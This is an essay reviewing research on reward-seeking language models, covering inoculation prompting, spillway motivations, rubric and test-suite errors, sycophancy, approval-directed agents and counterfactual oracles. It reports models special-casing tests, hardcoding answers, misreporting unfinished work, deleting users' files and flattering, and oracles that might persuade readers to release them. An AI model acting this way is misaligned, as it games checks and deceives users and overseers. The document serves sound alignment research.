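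Developers also select among models after training. They can run "honest tests", which truthfully offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A strict reward-seeker accepts, and developers who see this retrain or discard the model. Pure reward-seeking is therefore less likely to survive than the training loop alone would suggest. But repeated selection of this kind could leave only models whose motives the tests can't detect, or reward-seekers that have learned not to believe the offer.

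The three families behave differently in a session that nobody grades. A schemer can stop pursuing the score, like the robot whose weights are fixed, and a reward-seeker may act on the assumption that it is in training. An agent with a drive to make tests pass keeps acting on that drive. In the running example, it would special-case the customer's tests just as a counterfactual reward-seeker would, but without having any grader in mind.

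### Wanting something the model never observes

Ngo doubted that models would learn reward itself as a goal. During an episode, a model receives text, images and other data, but not its score, which is used afterwards to update the weights. Ngo expected goals about things a model can observe to be easier to learn, just as people find it easier to care about their children than about their genes. With enough training, models might eventually learn to pursue reward, but he guessed that they would already be superhuman by then.

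Christiano rejected the comparison because humans knew nothing about genes while they were evolving, whereas a language model will obviously understand what reward is during training. He suggested comparing the wish to have children with the wish to leave a legacy after death, since people want a legacy even though they will never observe it.

His stronger reply was that a model that aims only to do the task will score lower than one that aims for a good evaluation. Doing the task leads people to think it is done, which leads to a high score and then an update. But human evaluation is imperfect, so in plenty of training episodes the earlier steps happen without the later ones, or vice versa. On this view, Ngo was predicting that training would fail to find a model that scores better and isn't very complicated.

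I think this reply works better against the intended motive than against a kludge. Christiano more or less conceded this when he said that actually optimising reward doesn't do much better than various "soups of heuristics", so there is no strong prediction about which one training will find. He put the odds at roughly even. Coding also makes Ngo's nearer goals unusually easy to find, because the tests are often in the prompt and wanting them to pass works nearly as well as wanting the score.

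Ngo later narrowed his claim. He found it plausible that models would want reward for the current episode, or would pursue it as a means to some other goal, but he doubted that they would want long-term reward for its own sake. He argued that a model's final goals should be fairly stable, so by the time it understands reward, it will find it easier to adopt reward-seeking as a strategy than as a new final goal. If models do form their final goals before they understand reward, the result is closer to a schemer, which behaves as if graded only while it believes that scores still matter.

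### How a motive spreads

In 2026 researchers began to put these arguments into equations. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive how any trait of a model's answers changes in one update. Let $s$ measure how much of the trait an answer has, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which the update multiplies that answer's probability. If each answer keeps the same amount of the trait, the average level changes by

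$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

A trait spreads during training if the answers that have it tend to gain probability, even if the grader doesn't check for it. Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next.

For reward-seeking, let the trait be whether the model reasoned about the grader before answering, and let $p$ now be the share of answers where it did. If the update raises each answer's probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average, the equation becomes

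$$\Delta p \;\propto\; p\,(1-p)\,\big(\bar R_{\text{seeking}}-\bar R_{\text{other}}\big)$$

where the bracket is the difference in average score between answers with such reasoning and answers without it. With a difference of 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.0003 when one answer in a thousand has the trait and 0.027 when one in ten does, which is 90 times faster. At $p=0$ nothing happens, however large the advantage.

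Soubki and colleagues tested their equation on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggestion from "another person", which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training condition. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They measured how much a wrong suggestion shifted the model's answers towards it. Over 100 updates, the equation's predictions closely matched the measured changes. This is good evidence that the equation works, but a motive is much harder to measure than deference to a suggestion, which is visible in the answer.

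The factor $p$ explains why several groups now study the model before reinforcement learning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) varies how likely a base model is to produce a target behavior, first with a fixed string of text and then with a competition mathematics problem, and treats this initial coverage as what determines whether training succeeds. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which early differences grow. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies the same idea to motives, since the reward function can evaluate only those the model tries.

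Reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is rare at first, provided training is varied enough. *Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, models a competition between reasoning about the grader and ordinary skill at each task. In a single environment, reward-seeking wins if it starts with a higher success rate and ordinary skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or if it starts level and improves much faster. With more environments, practice in one carries over to others. If reasoning about graders carries over at least as well as task skills do, and gives an advantage on average, then adding environments increases reward-seeking. In the model, each tenfold drop in the initial frequency of reward-seeking can be offset by multiplying the number of environments by a roughly constant factor.

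The essay assumes that every answer either is reward-seeking or isn't, that transfers between environments simply add up, and that ordinary improvement at the task doesn't help an AI when it reasons about the grader. It calls these assumptions unrealistic. Relaxing the last one would make reward-seeking easier to reach. One commenter objected that the essay leaves out the computation needed for the extra reasoning. If thinking about the grader only helps an AI that already has the task skill, it may take less computation to keep improving the skill.

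*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops this approach into a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team checked it across several training pipelines and models. Such measurements are meant to give researchers a shared way to test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative.

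Results from actual training runs are mixed so far. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking rose over one run of OpenAI's o3, but the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, found no such effect in the open model Olmo 3. The equations also don't predict what a reward-seeker does when nothing is grading it. *Physics of RL* counts an answer as reward-seeking if the model reasons about wanting reward, for its own sake or as a means to something else. In the comments, its author remarked that such a model might behave perfectly well in unfamiliar situations if it asked what a hypothetical good reward model would reward there. A model that did this would still be a counterfactual reward-seeker, because it would be acting for the score an imagined grader would assign.

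### Changing the pressure

When the intended motive scores lower than its rivals, developers can try to close the gap. The obvious way is to fix the grader, but that is hard and gets harder as tasks become more difficult. Inoculation prompting changes the instructions instead. During training, developers tell the model that special-casing tests is acceptable, or even ask for it. A model that follows instructions then special-cases the tests and scores 0.9, the same as a reward-seeker. The score difference in the equation for $\Delta p$ falls to zero, so training no longer favors one motive over the other. In deployment, developers drop the instruction, and the model should stop hacking.

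Interest in inoculation prompting comes partly from a study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model knowledge of reward hacks, trained it in some of Anthropic's real coding environments, and found that learning to hack could make it badly misaligned in other ways. Inoculation prompting helps only partly. According to Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, models in that study still became somewhat misaligned with the prompts in place, and still hacked after training. *Steering RL training*, a benchmark of several interventions, found that the prompts gave modest protection against learning to hack but somewhat reduced performance, and that results varied a lot between runs.

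Redwood Research suggests that the leak occurs because a model needs computation to read the instruction and adjust its behavior to it. If the prompt recommends hacking in every training episode, a model that ignores the prompt and always hacks scores just as well with less computation.

The "spillway" proposal assumes that training on flawed graders will produce some score-seeking, and aims to control which kind. It is named after the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam. Before reinforcement learning begins, the developers teach the model to want a high score on the current task, by whatever criteria they state, and nothing beyond that. When a flawed grader rewards hacking, they hope the updates will strengthen this harmless desire instead of a worse one. In deployment, they tell the model that it will get the maximum score whatever it does. Every option then has the same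 score, so the desire for a high score no longer affects the model's choice, and even a weak desire to help the customer determines which option it picks.

The score in this proposal is the one a grader would assign, not a number stored anywhere. Redwood Research compares it to a good grade for a student who still takes pride in a piece of work after the teacher has recorded the wrong mark. An agent trained this way would be very close to a deliberately built counterfactual reward-seeker, with the developers telling it which grader to have in mind. The proposal works only if the model believes them. An agent that imagines the most likely way it could still be in training might picture the old grader and treat the promise of full marks as part of the test. The proposal therefore lists credulity among the traits developers would need to instil.

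Promising the model full marks has other risks. The desire for a high score might displace the better motives that are supposed to take over in deployment, and making that desire prominent might lead the model to hack earlier and more often. The promise also would not stop a hack that had become a reflex. To train reflexes away, Redwood Research suggests occasionally changing the reward, for instance by inverting it, and telling the model about the change. This favors models that check the stated criteria before they act.

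*Early stage empirical work on spillway motivations* reports a first test on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents about a persona with the spillway motivation, and then on worked examples of the persona's reasoning. Next, they used reinforcement learning to train it on 93 programming problems, each with one faulty test, so that a correct program couldn't get full marks but a program with the expected answers written into it could. In the prompts for this training, they told the model that its desire for score was unsatisfied. When they told it on held-out problems that the desire was satisfied, it hacked less, even though training had reinforced hacking.

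Commenters doubted that satisfaction was much of the reason the model hacked less when told it already had full marks. The model might instead have associated hacking with the wording of the training prompt, and one commenter proposed testing this by making the two prompts differ by only a few words. The comparison with inoculation prompting was also uneven, because the inoculated models got no preparatory training. When the researchers kept the documents but left out the worked examples, the model hacked as often when told it already had full marks as it had during training.

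## Where it departs from an agent that wants what its developers intend

An intent-aligned agent tries to do what its developers and users want, regardless of how a grader would score it. It acts differently from a counterfactual reward-seeker only when the grader gives its highest score to something other than the intended conduct. In the coding example, a grader that also reads the code scores the real fix (B) above special-casing the tests (C), so both agents attempt the fix. This grader gives an honest report of being stuck (A) a score of 0.3, when it should score 0.5 by the intended standard, but the error doesn't change what either agent does because B scores highest by both standards.

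An observer who watches a thousand such sessions is therefore as unsure of the agent's motive as before. Developers who train against misbehavior face the same difficulty. Højmark and colleagues warn that this training may change only the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list by researchers at Apollo Research, adds that a model might learn separately what graders check for in each kind of task. Good conduct on one kind of task would then be a poor guide to conduct on another.

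How wrong must a grader be to separate the two agents? *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the score from a language-model judge as true quality plus a bias plus random noise, where the bias covers such things as a preference for long answers, flattery and answers that vouch for themselves. Leave out the noise, and write $I(a)$ for how well option $a$ serves what people intended and $E(a)$ for the grader's error:

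$$S(a) = I(a) + E(a)$$

The reward-seeker prefers C to B when

$$E(C) - E(B) \;>\; I(B) - I(C)$$

The original grader, which mostly runs the tests, gives C 0.9 when it is worth −0.5, so it overrates C by 1.4. It scores B correctly. The intended standard puts B ahead of C by 1.1, which is less than the grader's error, so C gets the higher score and the reward-seeker special-cases the tests. If the grader overrated every option by the same amount, the two agents would always make the same choice.

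### Where graders go wrong

Some test suites pass programs that don't do the job. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses programming problems in which one expected value in the visible tests is wrong, so that every correct program fails a test. The instructions forbid special-casing and tell the agent to write ABORT and explain itself if it can't complete the task as specified. An intent-aligned agent submits a correct program that fails the faulty test, or aborts and reports the fault. A reward-seeker that expects the grader only to run the tests writes in the wrong answer. Its user sees every test pass, and discovers the problem when a real input produces the wrong result. (A reward-seeker that expects the grader to enforce the rule will abort, so an honest result doesn't rule one out.)

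The same error can affect a whole project. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with two sets of tests. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden ones combine features that the specification already requires to work together. For a database, a hidden test might run a single query that joins two tables, groups the rows and filters the result. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed the hidden ones. The largest gap between visible and hidden pass rates was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on those with over 25,000. One agent's compiler was a 2,900-line table that recognised the test inputs. Such a program would pass the visible tests but fail in ordinary use.

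Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. An agent that sincerely tried to build an operating system but fell short would also leave a gap, and weaker models had larger gaps. Lack of skill is a less convincing explanation for the compiler.

Rubrics can mistakenly reward answers that only look thorough. Suppose a rubric for medical questions gives one point for each of nine topics an answer mentions and one point if it contains no false statement. A short, accurate answer on five topics gets 6 points, while an answer that covers all nine but is wrong about two gets 9. An intent-aligned agent that is unsure of the other four topics gives the short answer or says what it doesn't know, while a reward-seeker covers all nine. The user sees longer answers with more disclaimers and may not notice the errors.

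These weights are close to real ones. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics they sampled rewarded the presence of something and only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or other faults. They trained a small model on medical questions with a fairly accurate grader, then had three leading models compare its answers with those of the original. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by about 1 point, factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness fell by almost 3. These results are better evidence of the grader's error than of the model's motive, because a small model could easily pick up padding as a habit without knowing that a rubric exists.

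A grader can't check some things at all, and can check others only with a lot of work. The score then depends on the agent's own account. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes a case in which a user asked Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks concurrently. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they ran hadn't changed, and the model described the result in its summary as an "additive approach". When the user asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

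A reward-seeker might do this. A grader who saw only the tests and the summary would score the work well, but once the user asks directly, a false answer is easy to catch, so admitting that work is missing scores better. An intent-aligned agent would have mentioned the missing work without being asked. To the user, the project seems to be going well until they ask the right question. The essay attributes such behavior mainly to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks, but its author suspects that a mixture of drives and habits is a more likely explanation than a single aim.

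Finally, a grader may check the task properly but miss damage elsewhere. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a script that appends one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. The agent meets the second requirement by emptying the source file. The merged file is correct and the task's test passes, but the user has lost the contents of the source file, which they never asked the agent to change.

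A reward-seeker is indifferent to the source file, and will keep it if that is just as easy and scores as well. An intent-aligned agent prefers to keep the file even if that takes more effort, provided it thinks of the danger. A well-meaning agent that carelessly overlooks the danger would also empty the file. On the benchmark's 150 tasks, leading agents passed the task's own test about 95% of the time, but passed it without causing the specified harm only 37% of the time. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which an earlier agent had already caused the harm.

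Similar side effects occur in tasks that were not selected this way. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks while appearing to finish the job. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses incident reports and finds that, among users whose awareness was known, 83% noticed the harm at once, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, because people seldom report damage they haven't noticed.

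### How each responds to information

As the encryption question showed, changing an agent's beliefs about its grader can help reveal its motive. Changing its beliefs about the user helps too. For example, the coding agent might learn one of two things. One is that the grader now reads the code and penalises special-casing. The other is that this customer would much rather hear that the agent is stuck than receive a risky fix, although the grader still mostly runs the tests.

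The reward-seeker switches from C to B in response to the news about the grader, and the intent-aligned agent switches from B to A in response to the news about the customer. Neither responds to the other piece of news, and an agent that special-cases by reflex ignores both.

A harder case is the AI that Alex Mallen describes in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*. It thinks of itself as a helpful assistant and tries to follow instructions as the user meant them, but training has convinced it that users want whatever the grader rewards. It special-cases the tests because it sincerely believes the customer is asking for this. Both pieces of news should change its behavior, the first because it treats the grader as a guide to what customers want, and the second because it cares about what they want.

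| Agent | Before any news | Grader now penalises special-casing | Customer prefers an honest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual reward-seeker | C | B | C |
| Intent-aligned agent | B | B | A |
| Assistant with the mistaken belief | C | B | A |
| Agent with a special-casing reflex | C | C | C |

The mistaken assistant is intent-aligned by the definition above, since it tries to do what people want and is wrong about what that is. For most purposes, though, it behaves like a reward-seeker. Mallen suggests only that it "might be more inclined to better behavior" if someone convinced it that the user didn't want what the grader rewards. How much that helps depends on how firmly it holds its mistaken belief. If it explains away every complaint as something the customer doesn't really mean, no evidence about what the customer wants will change its behavior, and its row in the table becomes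 identical to the reward-seeker's.

Training could plausibly produce such an assistant. An agent that reads "fix the bug" as "make the tests pass" scores higher on badly graded tasks than one that reads it literally, so training favors the misreading. The Apollo researchers argue that each time a model sees a conflict between rewarded and intended behavior, training reinforces putting the reward first. The mistaken assistant never sees a conflict and, in effect, assumes it has the permission that inoculation prompts give deliberately. Such a misreading is therefore a poor explanation for an agent that cheats on the faulty-test problems, where the instructions explicitly forbid special-casing.

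In practice, information about the grader is hard to separate from information about what developers want. Developers write rubrics to capture what they want, so an intent-aligned agent should treat a new rubric as some evidence about their wishes. Højmark and colleagues call this "belief transfer". For example, a model that learns that its grader rewards a certain coding style may adopt the style because it infers that users like it too. Graders also usually give credit for following instructions, so a reward-seeker should pay attention to what the customer says. A clean test therefore needs a case where the grader's criteria conflict with the developer's wishes, and researchers have now run experiments of this kind.

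In an example from the same work, a user asked an OpenAI model from late in training for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. An intent-aligned agent would have given an odd number, because the metadata was no reason to think the user wanted anything else.

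### Searching for the grader's mistakes

So far the reward-seeker has exploited errors that were easy to find. Alex Turner argues that an agent motivated by a grader's output will also search for them. His standard example is an AI meant to make diamonds, in which an actor proposes plans and a grader estimates how many diamonds each plan will yield. If the actor wants high estimates, it will prefer a plan that tricks the grader into an enormous estimate over one that makes a lot of diamonds. Turner also compares a child who cares about working hard at school with one who cares about doing whatever their mother would evaluate as working hard. Only the second child has a reason to look for ways to fool her.

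Turner says that this claim is about what an agent wants, and that grading an agent during training doesn't by itself make it want high grades. The grader also doesn't have to exist: an agent could aim for plans that Albert Einstein would rate highly if he thought about them for a while. The argument therefore applies directly to a counterfactual reward-seeker, which works for an imagined score.

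A simple calculation illustrates the effect of search. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 plans, and both the true quality of the plans and the grader's errors follow independent normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest score will score about 4.6 on average, half from quality and half from error. Its true quality of about 2.3 is still good, though lower than the 3.2 or so of the best plan available. The result is much worse if even a few plans fool the grader so completely that the errors in their scores are far bigger than any real difference in quality, because a wide search will find them. Turner expects the problem to be mild when an agent has few actions to choose from and serious when it can choose among, for example, all three-paragraph pieces of text.

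An intent-aligned agent also has to estimate the quality of its plans, and will sometimes choose a plan because its estimate is too high. But when it suspects such an error, it lowers the estimate. The reward-seeker instead counts any error it can predict the grader will make as part of the plan's score.

Turner also thinks the design is wasteful, because one part of the system tries to trick the grader while another part tries not to be tricked. One of his defenders in the comments went further, saying that even an unaligned agent should give up this way of thinking on reflection, since it works against the agent's own interests. Another commenter replied that an agent that only wants high outputs from the grader has no other standard by which the grader could be mistaken, so it would count a plan that fools the grader as a success. The defender conceded the point, which leaves the conflict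 between the agent and the people who built it.

The critic then argued that this conflict isn't unique to graders. People who try to give an AI a direct desire for diamonds may get the desire slightly wrong, and the AI will then pursue things that satisfy its version of the desire rather than theirs. The defender answered that such an AI has no particular reason to widen the gap between the two, whereas an agent that wants high grades has a reason to study how its grader works and where it fails. They didn't settle which kind of agent would be better to build. The most important point for predicting how a reward-seeker will act is the concession that more intelligence or reflection gives it no reason to start caring about what the grader was supposed to measure.

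### Better graders

Improving the grader changes what a reward-seeker does, perhaps very quickly. Redwood Research expects such an agent to need little retraining, because it mainly has to update its beliefs about what earns a high score. If the agent trusts its developers, describing the new grader in the prompt might be enough. The purpose of the better grader is to get better work out of the agent, and Redwood Research doesn't expect it to align the agent.

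Results from training runs show that improving a grader can fix some errors while others appear elsewhere. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes work on coding models at Alibaba. The team had removed future commits from the training repositories so that a model could not find the answer in a project's history. After that and other repairs, searching the history was no longer associated with higher scores, but looking up the published solution elsewhere was. Models did this in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72% of those attempts passed the tests, compared with 60% overall.

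The team then added a monitor that reads the whole record of an attempt and lowers the reward for such shortcuts. Across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed by a monitored shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share that passed without one rose from 40% to 61%. These figures rely on the monitor to identify shortcuts, so any that it misses count as honest passes. The team kept adding newly discovered shortcuts to its list during training, and concluded that no fixed reward function stays effective as models become more capable.

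Mahmoud and colleagues found something similar with rubrics. A more accurate grader cut the decline in overall quality on medical questions from 2.26 points to 0.95, but couldn't remove it, because the rubric left out much of what makes an answer good. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a narrower repair for a judge that gives high scores to answers that merely claim to be correct. It requires the judge to quote the text that earns each point. A reward-seeker then has to supply text the judge can quote, which is closer to giving a good answer but still not the same.

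So a better grader shrinks the set of tasks on which the two agents differ, leaving those that are hardest to check. It also makes the difference harder to find. Developers can look for it by keeping a high-quality grader out of training and comparing its scores with those of the training grader. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps and takes a widening gap as the sign that a model is catering to its training grader. A schemer or a bundle of habits could also produce such a gap, so it doesn't identify a reward-seeker. If the developers also train on the better grader, the model's work may improve, but they can no longer use that grader as an independent check.

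## Where it departs from an agent that wants approval

Many graders are people, or models that predict what people will like. An agent trained on such graders might come to want the score, or it might become an approval-seeker, which wants people to think well of its work. Approval can mean the user's immediate opinion of a reply, or the opinion an overseer would form after considering it properly.

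Suppose a user sends an assistant a business plan for a café and adds that they can't stand flattery. The plan can't work because the rent is higher than the café could plausibly earn. The assistant's training rubric gave points for warmth and encouragement. The assistant can praise the plan openly, or write a frank review that points out the rent problem. It can also flatter in disguise, by complimenting the user on wanting blunt feedback, criticizing two trivial details and leaving out the rent. Suppose also that the three replies rate as follows.

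| Reply | User's approval now | Approval after reflection | Score from the training rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open praise | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Disguised flattery | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Frank review | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

An agent that wants present approval stops praising the plan openly once the user objects, but it has no reason to drop flattery the user won't recognise. If it can't think of a convincing disguise, it writes a frank review. An agent that wants reflective approval writes the frank review in either case, since the user will be glad of it after going through the accounts. The counterfactual reward-seeker understands the user's request but keeps praising the plan, because the request doesn't change the rubric.

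The request might still change the score if the grader also gives credit for following instructions. If the grader took more than 0.1 off open praise after such a request, the reward-seeker would switch to disguised flattery and give the same reply as the present-approval seeker. It would write the frank review only if the grader took more than 0.4 off open praise and more than 0.3 off disguised flattery.

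The score and the user's approval can also differ under a less crude rubric. A reward model learns from many people's ratings, and most of those people may enjoy encouragement more than this user does. If the score is the user's own rating, the first and third columns match, and the two agents give the same reply.

What a user approves of in the moment can also differ greatly from what they would approve of on reflection. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) describes reports of conversations in which users were frightened or unsure about what they were experiencing, and the assistant kept affirming their interpretation instead of suggesting a mundane explanation. Relatives who later read the exchanges said the users had come to treat ordinary supportive language as part of the evidence that their delusions were true.

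### Why sycophancy is weak evidence

Sycophancy covers at least two behaviors, which *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes with an arithmetic example. If a user says that 18 − 12 = 5, a model that can do the subtraction correctly might still agree, which is sycophantic agreement, or tell the user they are brilliant, which is sycophantic praise. Either might come from a wish to please the user, a wish to score well with a grader that rewards pleasant answers, or a habit with no aim.

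Sycophancy is usually explained by graders' preferences. According to *PARROT* (2025), Sharma and colleagues analysed about 15,000 pairs of answers and estimated that people were about 6% more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's beliefs. Training against a model of those choices then amplified sycophancy. If graders' preferences were the full explanation, sycophancy would at least be evidence that a model had learned what its grader likes.

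But much sycophancy appears before any grader has scored the model. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at each stage of training. One benchmark measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user pushed back. The base versions, which had only learned to predict text, did this between 59% and 78% of the time, and the finished models between 43% and 68%. A second benchmark measured how often models agreed with users' opinions. That rate rose from about 72% to between 80% and 92% after the models learned from example answers. The next stage, training on people's preferences, raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

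So a model can be highly sycophantic without having had a score to seek. Later training may still add to sycophancy, however. One model's agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 93.5% in a final round of reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The example answers could also reflect a grader's tastes if other chat models wrote them, as is common. And a model that first flatters out of inherited habit can later do it for the score, if it learns that flattery raises its score. All three models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so they may have been less able to reason about graders than the largest models.

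The preference data is also less one-sided than the usual explanation implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets and found that people preferred the more validating answer only slightly on average, that ties were common, and that the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. A reward-seeker that understood such a grader accurately would flatter selectively. Indiscriminate flattery therefore looks more like a habit, or like the behavior of a reward-seeker that understands its grader poorly.

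Other findings are equally ambiguous. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which 11 models, in 48% of cases, sided with whichever party to a moral conflict was asking. An agent that wants present approval would do this, but so would one whose grader sees only one conversation at a time. The paper also cites work in which a user stating an opinion reliably triggered sycophancy, while a claim of expertise made almost no difference. This is mild evidence that sycophancy is a habit, since an agent trying to please a particular user should adjust to who that user is.

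A model may pursue different targets in different settings. Højmark and colleagues suggest that one model might rely on rules of thumb about what satisfies users in ordinary chat, but reason explicitly about graders in agentic tasks that resemble its training.

The model's response to the café owner's request is better evidence of its motive than the flattery itself, but it isn't decisive. If the flattery stops, the model may want the user's approval, want to help, or expect a grader to check that it followed the request. If the flattery continues, the model may be a counterfactual reward-seeker, flatter by reflex, or believe that people who say they hate flattery don't mean it. As with the coding agent, giving the model new information about the grader would help distinguish these explanations.

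### Approval on reflection

In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed building agents that aim at reflective approval. His example has a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. For each action open to it, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give if he considered that action at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

$$V_{\text{approval}}(a) = \mathbb{E}[H(a)]$$

where $H(a)$ is Hugh's considered rating of action $a$. Hugh doesn't have to rate anything for this to be well defined, so the objective is as hypothetical as the counterfactual reward-seeker's. The two formulas differ only in whose verdict they contain.

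Arthur tries to take actions that Hugh would rate highly, rather than to produce results that Hugh would like. In chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if it can see better ones. This limits Arthur to what both it and Hugh can recognise as good, but Christiano thought this design would fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur does half-hearted work, and Hugh notices. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal of its own would have a reason to hide the mistake.

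A later version of the proposal is very close to ordinary training. The system usually acts without review, but with a small probability it first sends a description of the action to a human operator, who scores it between −1 and 1. The system learns to choose the action that would score highest if the operator reviewed it. *Human in counterfactual loop*, also by Christiano, describes the general pattern as a system that rarely consults a human but always does what it predicts the human would have told it to do. Such a system is a counterfactual reward-seeker with the human operator as its grader.

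The safety case for an approval-directed agent depends on the quality of the operator's judgement. The operator can take time and can call on other approval-directed agents to look for faults in the suggested action. Christiano considered this help critical. A test script or a language model with a short rubric provides no comparable scrutiny. If developers graded all their training episodes this carefully, a counterfactual reward-seeker would write the café owner a frank review.

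Even a well-informed judge can mislead the agent by how it assigns ratings. Christiano imagines that Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance it will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. Suppose Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0. Driving then has an expected rating of 0.99 and taking a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh could prevent this by rating an unnecessary detour at 0.995, since he barely minds the delay. The detour's expected rating would then be just over 0.995, so Arthur would take it.

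Critics raised a problem with search that Alex Turner later argued applies to graders in general. If Arthur simulates Hugh's reaction to every possible plan, it will eventually find a description that brainwashes the simulated Hugh into approving. One reply was that this danger comes from searching over long sequences of actions, and that Hugh can judge single steps more safely, particularly if he and his helpers are smarter than the process that suggests them. Christiano also hoped to make the agent's reasoning approval-directed, so that it wouldn't look for such a description, because Hugh wouldn't approve of looking. But unless someone can say what it means for a system to reason in an approved way, the same problem recurs within the agent's reasoning.

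Someone who reflected on a question for an extremely long time might come to care less about the real world, or decide that they were living in a simulation. Christiano therefore preferred something like what Hugh would say after thinking for a few hours at his desk under normal conditions.

### Armstrong's counterfactual oracle

An oracle, in this literature, is an AI that can only answer questions. It can still affect the world through people who act on its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst: at least one possible answer would persuade its readers to release the oracle, and release would earn it the maximum reward. An ordinary reward-maximising oracle gives that answer. Their remedy is to reward the oracle only when nobody reads what it wrote:

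1. People ask about something they can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle writes its answer, $o$.
3. A random event $E$, called an erasure, occurs with a small probability.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. An automated system waits for the true value $F$ and pays the oracle according to how close it came.
5. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of 0, and only then read the answer.

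The oracle's expected reward is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[R'\mid o] = P(E)\,\mathbb{E}[S(F,o)\mid E]$$

where $S$ is a scoring rule that pays best, on average, for an honest estimate. One such rule is $-(F-o)^2$. Since nobody reads the answer when there is an erasure, the answer can't influence $F$, and the oracle does best by reporting what it expects $F$ to be in that case. A persuasive message earns nothing. If there is an erasure, it has no reader, and if there isn't, the oracle has already received its 0.

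This is the formula for received reward, with erasure in place of grading. The oracle can't change the odds of an erasure, so by Armstrong and O'Rourke's indifference result, it acts as though an erasure were certain.

They also trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Predictions were partly self-fulfilling, because when people read one, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have made plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would make 6 if nobody saw a forecast, the network learned to predict 6, because it learned only from erased episodes. Once people read that prediction, the company made 7.8. An oracle scored on published forecasts could have predicted 10.5 and been exactly right, because $0.7\times 6 + 0.6\times 10.5 = 10.5$. The counterfactual oracle's forecasts are less accurate once people read them, but it has no incentive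 to use them to influence what happens.

### Can an oracle be kept to its objective?

The design restricts what people can ask. They can learn whether a medical treatment works only if someone tests it after an erasure. They also mustn't respond to an erasure by putting the question to a second oracle, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second's answer. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, think operators would be tempted to do this, perhaps by rephrasing the question.

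The same problem arises when oracles have separate owners. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask an oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that its own answer will stay hidden but expects people to read the other's, and the two can settle only on self-confirming predictions. In *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong concedes that each oracle could even hide in its answer the design of an AI that would give the other maximum reward. Whether they would do so depends on how they make decisions and on the precautions around them. One possible fix is to erase the answers of all oracles with overlapping forecasts together, but the operators would have to know about every such oracle.

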